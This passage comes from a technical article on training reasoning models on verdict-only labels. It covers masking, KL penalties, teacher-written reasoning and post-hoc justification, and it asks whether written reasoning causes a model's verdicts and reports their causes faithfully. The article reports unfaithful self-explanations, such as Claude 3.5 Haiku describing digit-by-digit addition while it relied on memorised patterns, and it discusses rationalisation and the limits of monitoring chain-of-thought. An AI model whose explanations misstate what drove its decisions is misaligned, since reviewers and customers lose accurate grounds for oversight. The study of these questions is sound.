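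The researchers then estimated the weights the models actually used from 50 new choices per character. In separate requests, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

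A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models inspect their own decisions. Learning the preferences may, as a side effect, have taught the models to describe them. Such a description would contain true information about the model's choices without having influenced any of them.

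Smaller models were much worse at reporting their preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest learned to report its preferences accurately, and only late in training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Li and Debnath's banking model and Mendi and Bent's classifier are those sizes, so an operator should not assume that such a model can explain its choices.

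Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish accurate reports from grounded ones, which come from the same process that produces the choices. They built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but only one reported accurately. For every model, they measured how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accurate reporters seem to use some of the same machinery for both tasks. This method requires access to the weights, but it doesn't require checking the content of the reports.

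### Causing a verdict and reporting its causes

Whether reasoning helped to cause a verdict is a separate question from whether it correctly describes the verdict's causes. The model in the earlier example refuses only late returns of headphones but writes down only the day count. The count helps to cause the verdict, but the written reasoning leaves out the product. If such a model refuses first and then writes "late returns of headphones are refused", the explanation is correct but came too late to cause the verdict.

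*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for a faithful explanation. Changing a step should be able to change the conclusion. The conclusion should result from the steps, not from an unmentioned factor. The steps should include every critical cause. They should also meet the standards of good reasoning, such as those of logic or law. The paper treats this last requirement less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

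Some explanations that fail these requirements are more harmful than others. Barez and colleagues call reasoning that argues for a biased answer actively misleading, but they consider reasoning that only omits a shortcut useful if someone validates it. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was right and the method it described was valid, but the description left out the memorised patterns.

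How much of this matters depends on what the verdict model is for.

| Use | Must the reasoning cause the verdict? | Must it report the causes correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases when nobody reads the reasons | no | no |
| Improving accuracy on cases that need several steps | yes | no |
| Checking whether a verdict follows the rules | no | no, but the argument must be sound |
| Finding out what drives a model's past verdicts | no | yes |
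| Telling a customer what would have changed the outcome | no | yes |
| Watching the reasoning for signs of a bad decision | yes | yes, for the factors that matter |

A supervisor who only wants to know whether refusing the headphones was right can check the dates and the rule, so an argument from the untuned model is enough. A customer who is told that the return was two days late needs more, because that explanation implies that an earlier return would have been accepted. The shop can test this by rerunning the case with a return after 28 days.

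To find out what influences past verdicts, the shop can vary the product, the price and the number of days across a few hundred invented cases and estimate each factor's weight from the direct verdicts, as Plunkett and colleagues did. It can then compare these weights with the reasons the model gives. If the product has a large weight but the model never mentions it, the explanations are incomplete, even if the day count is always correct.

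Monitoring is the most demanding use of written reasoning. If the model can reach a bad verdict without writing anything down, a reviewer can't take reassurance from harmless reasoning. The model must need the written reasoning to reach its verdict, and the reasoning must reveal the factors the reviewer is looking for. The first condition is especially doubtful for a verdict-trained model, because its training rewarded it for deciding without written reasoning.

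## Training on verdicts without losing the reasoning

An organisation that kept its untuned model and labelled records can retrain the model with a method that does less harm to its reasoning. Some methods change the loss, and others change the training data.

| Recipe | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the empty reasoning block | a chat template that adds the block | almost nothing, but the evidence conflicts |
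| Mask the block and add a KL penalty | the same, plus the untuned model for comparison | an extra pass through the untuned model for each training batch |
| Train on a teacher's reasoning | a stronger model that can solve the cases and is allowed to see them | writing and checking the reasoning; unsolved cases drop out |
| Train the verdict after the model's own correct reasoning | cases that the untuned model already gets right | a reasoned response for every case, and little new learning |
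| Replay earlier reasoning data | reasoning examples to mix in | a slightly larger training set |
| Put the justification after the verdict | a justification for every recorded verdict | longer training targets, and text that cannot shape the verdict |

Any recipe that keeps the model reasoning before its verdict also makes every later response slower and more expensive.

### Masking the empty block

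With a mask, the model still reads the empty block in each training row, but the software leaves the block's tokens out of the loss. Writing ∅ for the block and *y* for what follows it, as before, the loss becomes

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅)

The term that rewarded the model for skipping its reasoning is gone. Nothing in the new loss encourages reasoning either.

Twist and colleagues tried two versions on their chemistry data, one that masked only the block and one that also masked the prompt. They also trained each model on reasoning written by a teacher. The table shows the final results in per cent, where VR is the valid reasoning rate.

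| Model | Training | Chemistry VR | Chemistry accuracy | GSM8K VR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | block masked | 81.4 | 42.8 | 99.8 | 96.5 |
| | block and prompt masked | 83.0 | 45.1 | 99.6 | 96.5 |
| | teacher's reasoning | 99.2 | 50.8 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | block masked | 61.9 | 20.7 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| | block and prompt masked | 71.3 | 31.8 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| | teacher's reasoning | 23.6 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
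| Llama-R1-8B | block masked | 61.7 | 41.8 | 100.0 | 71.7 |
| | block and prompt masked | 53.7 | 38.9 | 99.0 | 77.5 |
| | teacher's reasoning | 98.2 | 55.3 | 100.0 | 68.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | block masked | 75.4 | 44.3 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| | block and prompt masked | 82.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 92.6 |
| | teacher's reasoning | 97.9 | 44.7 | 100.0 | 92.8 |

With their default templates and no mask, Qwen, Llama and Nemotron lost almost all their valid reasoning on chemistry. Masking preserved it in 54% to 83% of responses.

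Masking also lowered Qwen's chemistry accuracy from 54.1% to between 42.8% and 45.1%, mostly because of unfinished reasoning. With the reasoning block and prompt masked, 16% of responses never finished the block, so they scored zero. The rest were about 54% accurate, the same as without masking.

For Olmo, masking the block preserved less reasoning on GSM8K (69%) than including it in the loss (80%). This fits the earlier suggestion that Olmo learned from those rows to close its block, because masking also removes the closing tag from the loss.

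Li and Debnath got a very different result when they masked the empty reasoning block and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on bare answers to GSM8K problems. The model's valid reasoning rate was 0%, and its accuracy was 32.8%, about the same as the 34.5% without a mask. On the banking queries, the same training produced reasoning blocks that almost all contained just the label. They suspect that the recovery Twist and colleagues measured means less than it seems to.

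Twist and colleagues' masked Qwen model probably wrote at length in its block. It left 16% to 18% of its chemistry responses unfinished, and a model that only copies a short answer into its block should nearly always finish. Twist and colleagues did not check what their masked models wrote in the block, so some of it may have been empty repetition.

### Why the two results may differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

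| | Twist and colleagues | Li and Debnath |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
| Training target | an explanation, then the answer | a bare number or label |
| Training examples | 2,674 | 900 (mathematics), about 7,800 (banking) |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |
| Updates | about 2,000 | about 110 (mathematics), about 980 (banking) |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
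| Adapter rank | 16 | 32 |

The total amount of training probably doesn't explain the mathematics result. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is about 0.02 for Twist and colleagues and 0.011 for Li and Debnath, but Li and Debnath's adapter settings double the effect of each change, so the totals are roughly equal. The higher learning rate could still matter, since Sheikh found that a high rate did more damage than a low one when the product was the same.

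The training targets look like the best explanation for why masking failed for Li and Debnath but not for Twist and colleagues. A bare number after an empty block teaches the model to give a complete answer without any working, and the model may then do so at the first opportunity, which on the banking queries was inside the reasoning block. Twist and colleagues' targets began with an explanation, so any habit that spread into the block would have been one of explaining. They also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems from OrcaMath, whose answers show the working, and masking again preserved most of the reasoning, so the subject alone does not explain Li and Debnath's result.

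The choice of model may contribute, because Qwen3-8B already had a mode for answering after an empty block, and training on such rows may have changed mainly that mode. Li and Debnath's untuned model refused to answer mathematics problems when they closed its block, which suggests it had no such mode. But masking also helped Llama and Nemotron, which have no switch of this kind.

To test the role of the targets directly, someone could remove the explanations from Twist and colleagues' chemistry rows and repeat the masked training. Nobody appears to have done this. Until someone does, an organisation whose records contain only labels should expect a result closer to Li and Debnath's.

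### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes it costly for the model to move away from its untuned version. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p*₀ is the untuned model and *p* the model in training, a common form of the loss is

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) + *β* Σₜ Σᵥ *p*₀(*v*) log [*p*₀(*v*) / *p*(*v*)]

The inner sum runs over every possible token *v* at position *t*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. When training an adapter, the software can compute *p*₀ by switching the adapter off, so it needs no second copy of the model.

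Suppose that, just after the opening tag, the untuned model has a 99.9% chance of starting to reason and a 0.1% chance of closing the block. If training changes these to 99% and 1%, the divergence at that position is 0.007. If training instead reverses the original probabilities, the divergence is 6.9. The penalty is therefore small when the model skips reasoning slightly more often, but large when it almost always does.

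With both the mask and the penalty, Li and Debnath's Qwen model reasoned in 99% of its GSM8K responses and scored 96.0%. On the harder MATH-500 it scored 77.9%, almost the same as the untuned model's 78.3%. The recipe worked equally well for gpt-oss-20b, but Gemma-4-31B reasoned in only 30% of its responses and scored 66.5%, with large differences between runs.

Li and Debnath trace this to the chat templates. Gemma's template adds no empty block, so there was nothing to mask and only the penalty remained. In its training rows, the label appears where reasoning would normally start, so the verdict loss and the penalty probably conflict at that token. For gpt-oss, the mask removed the header that introduces the final answer. The software reported masking something in every row, but that didn't show it had masked a reasoning block.

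They conclude that neither the mask nor the penalty works alone. But they tested the mask alone only on Qwen and the penalty alone only on Gemma, so the penalty alone might work better on Qwen than their conclusion implies.

The penalty also preserves the weaknesses of the original reasoning. In the earlier version of the study, Qwen's answers followed a planted error 0.3% of the time on banking queries and 47.8% of the time on competition mathematics, both close to the untuned model's rates. If a model's answers didn't depend on its reasoning before training, they probably won't after training with this recipe.

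### Reasoning written by a teacher

A teacher model can write the reasoning steps missing from the training records. Li and Debnath had three large models each write two solutions to every training case, and kept the solutions whose answer matched the label. The three models they trained on these solutions reasoned in 99% to 100% of GSM8K responses, regardless of template, and scored between 93.5% and 97.2%.

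The banking results were much worse. With a fixed list of intents, the models scored 82% to 84%, 9 to 13 points below verdict-only training. In six attempts, no teacher found the right intent for 1,002 of the 7,809 messages. Many of these depended on the bank's own filing conventions, so the training set lost cases that could be learned only from the records.

When several solutions were available, Li and Debnath also tried choosing the one most likely under the student model. This raised scores by 1.1 points on average with no added overhead, but lowered them by 4.8 points in the worst case. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned more from its own reasoning than from that of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. It attributes this to the student having to learn a new style along with the task when the reasoning comes from another model.

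Twist and colleagues used a cheaper method, giving GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asking for a short summary of the steps between them. In three of the models, this preserved more chemistry reasoning than masking did. The method failed badly in Olmo, mostly because the model ended its response before closing the block, and they could not establish why.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that needs no outside teacher. A copy of the model is given the recorded answer, and training moves the model's own responses towards what that copy would write. The method let Olmo-3-7B-Think adapt to a medical task using answers that contained no reasoning, so it is worth trying if simpler remedies fail.

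### Training on cases the model already solves

Mendi and Bent wanted to avoid using reasoning written by anyone who knew the answer. They had the untuned Qwen3-8B reason about when to speak up in a conversation and kept only the responses that ended in the right decision. They then trained the model on those responses, leaving its reasoning in the context but computing the loss only on the decision token. After training, the model still reasoned in about 99% of cases.

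The untuned model's macro-F1 with reasoning was 0.536. The masked training lowered it to 0.455 when opportunities to speak made up 13% of the training cases, as in the test, and to 0.357 when they made up half. The clear drop to 0.455 contradicts Mendi and Bent's statement that performance holds steady when the training and test shares match. With the half-and-half mix, the model's AUROC was 0.66, close to the original 0.637, so it distinguished the cases about as well as before but spoke too often. Mendi and Bent give no AUROC for the 13% mix, so the cause of that drop is unclear.

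The model had so little to learn because of how the training cases were selected. The untuned model missed 22 of the roughly 38 opportunities in the test set, and the selection removes opportunities like those from the training data. The remaining cases produce almost no loss. If the model gives the right decision a probability of 99% after its own reasoning, the loss is 0.01, whereas a confident mistake, with 1% on the right decision, would produce a loss of 4.6. Because the reasoning is masked, the training also cannot improve the steps that lead to the mistakes.

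Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on unsolved cases, but it had a related problem. Mendi and Bent sampled eight responses to each case and rewarded each one according to how far it beat the group's average. If all eight wrongly stay silent, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. About 15 of every 16 groups had identical rewards, including those in which every response was right. Larger and more varied samples reduced this to about 3 in 16, but the score still did not rise, so identical rewards were not the only obstacle.

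### Reasoning written from a known answer

The obvious way to include unsolved cases is to show a model the recorded verdict and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Suppose the shop's records show that it refused headphones returned after 28 days. A model asked to explain the refusal may miscount the days as 31 or invent a damaged box. A model trained on many such explanations learns to choose a verdict first and then find facts to fit it.

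Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe the problem as a mismatch between training and use. The training text comes from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*), where the writer of the reasoning *z* knows both the case *x* and its answer *y*, but the trained model has to produce reasoning for a new case from *p*(*z* | *x*), without the answer. Reasoning written towards a known answer tends to be direct and confident, with few of the false starts and checks needed when the answer is unknown.

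Peng and colleagues measured how much the writer relied on the answer by comparing its uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view. Telling the writer not to reveal the answer increased this reliance from 47.5 to 52.5 on a rescaled measure, although slightly fewer of the answer's own words appeared in the reasoning. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid stating it.

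Asking for an outline first worked better. The writer lists abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the result, then expands them into full reasoning. The measure fell to 33.3, even though the writer still sees the answer.

Peng and colleagues then trained models on 100,000 general chat questions with each kind of reasoning. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% before training and 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning. It scored 35.0% with the instruction to hide the answer, 40.0% with outlines, and 44.2% with outlines from a specially trained writer.

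Rationalisation may not account for the whole fall on AIME. The training data contained little competition mathematics, and Peng and colleagues did not run the same test on a model trained with reasoning written without the answer. They did make that comparison on a smaller dataset, using a test of open-ended questions, and found a much smaller difference. The model trained with reasoning written without the answer scored 45.2, and the one trained with reasoning written from the answer scored 44.0.

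*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a way to filter such text. The method trains a generator to write reasoning from a question and its answer. It then gives the question and the reasoning, without the answer, to the model that will train on them, and keeps the reasoning only if that model reaches the right answer. This removes explanations that don't support their verdict. An explanation that merely states the verdict would pass, so the operator still needs to check for those. The filter also can't catch an invented fact, such as the damaged box, that makes a wrong refusal look justified.

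### Replay and fresh solutions

Replay mixes some earlier training data into the new training. Sheikh tested it on his drilled model in the gentler run of instruction training. Without replay, the drilled model had lost 13.1 points more forced accuracy in that run than the once-trained model. When 6.25% of each batch (2 examples in 32) came from the model's original solutions, the extra loss was 1.1 points, which could be chance.

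Sheikh tried replay only in this gentle stage, not in the harsher ones or with bare answers as targets. People who adapt a released model also rarely have its original reasoning data. They could instead sample reasoning from the untuned model, much as he did to create his solutions, but replaying such samples during verdict-only training is untested.

Fresh solutions protect a model earlier, while it is learning to reason. Each time a problem repeats, the model sees a different correct solution. Sheikh's fresh-solution model saw the same problems as often as the drilled model, but after the stage with bare answers its forced accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 22.5% for the drilled model. The method needs eight correct solutions per problem, which is practical if the model can already solve most of the problems.

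This matters to an organisation that first teaches a model its own way of reasoning and later trains it on verdicts. It protects the model's ability to reason that way, but not necessarily its habit of opening the reasoning block. The harsh instruction stage suppressed that habit even in models that Sheikh had not drilled.

### Putting the justification after the verdict

A model can also give its verdict first and justify it afterwards. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, asked 13 models to do this on nine tests, with reasoning modes off or absent. This was more accurate than plain direct answering in 85% of the combinations of model and test. The operator can stop the response after the answer, so the method adds almost no time.

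Sin and colleagues suggest that a model prepares for later text while it produces earlier text, so asking it to justify its answer afterward affects how it computes that answer. On graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was 35.9% when they asked for a justification and 32.6% when they asked for a summary, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

They also trained ten models on justifications, leaving the answer out of the loss. This improved on direct answering in 91% of combinations. In a test on one of the models, its own justifications worked better than those of a stronger model. A verdict model has to learn the organisation's labels, so it would need the label in the loss as well. Nobody appears to have tested training on both.

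The largest gains came on tests that demand more reasoning, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, while gains on GSM8K were small and mixed. Answering first still scored far below working the problem out. Qwen3.5-9B solved 25.6% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 24.6% when set up to justify its answer afterward. The similarly sized, untuned reasoning models that Twist and colleagues tested solved 86% to 97%. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that a model that answers first cannot break the problem down beforehand. They recommend answering first for small models on simple tasks, where speed matters and written reasoning often contains mistakes, which can't affect an answer the model has already given.

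This format avoids the mismatch that Peng and colleagues describe, because the verdict is already in the model's context when it writes the justification, both in training and in use. But the justification is always an answer-conditioned rationale, so it had no influence on the verdict, although a reviewer can still check its argument.

### Choosing a recipe for three kinds of decision

Suppose a support desk sorts 10,000 messages a day into a fixed list of intents, and nobody reads the reasons. Based on Li and Debnath's Qwen results, verdict-only training would misfile about 670 messages a day, compared with 1,100 for masking with a KL penalty and 1,670 for training on a teacher's reasoning. The reasoning wouldn't be worth generating either. When Li and Debnath made their teacher-trained banking models answer without reasoning, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +2.1 points.

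Losing the reasoning is acceptable here as long as the desk uses the model only for verdicts. The desk should keep the adapter separate so that the untuned model stays available for other work. Li and Debnath warn that such classifiers fail on unfamiliar wording, but their classification tests changed the labels rather than the wording. The desk should therefore test the model on some newly worded messages.

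A second desk expects to add intents. In the Qwen results, verdict-only training scores 4.3 points higher than masking with a KL penalty while the labels stay fixed, but 4.2 points lower on the test with added intents. Masking with the penalty is therefore better only if the desk spends more than about half its time with intents that the model has not trained on. In the gpt-oss results, the threshold is about two thirds. Both estimates are rough because the scores with fixed labels come from single runs.

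A desk that can retrain within a few days of adding an intent should probably stay with verdict-only training, while one that can retrain only once a year has more reason to preserve the reasoning. The second desk should still compare its tuned model with the untuned one, because none of Li and Debnath's recipes significantly beat the untuned model on unseen categories.

The shop's problem is different because a supervisor must be able to audit its refunds. Teacher reasoning is the most promising choice because it was the only recipe in Li and Debnath's tests that made banking answers depend noticeably on real reasoning. The shop would give a teacher the written rule and the facts of each past return, but not the verdict. If the teacher reaches the recorded verdict, its reasoning can go into the training set.

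Where they disagree, a person should look at the case. A clerk may have refused the headphones after 28 days by mistake, in which case the shop should drop the example from the data. Or the staff may have been following an unwritten rule, such as that opened earphones can't be resold. The shop would then have to write that rule down before any model could reason from it honestly.

After training, the shop would change the day count in the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes to match. It might not, since the teacher-trained Qwen model followed planted errors in only 16% of banking cases. If the verdict doesn't change, the shop can use the model only to read the two dates from the customer's message, and use ordinary software to count the days and apply the limit.
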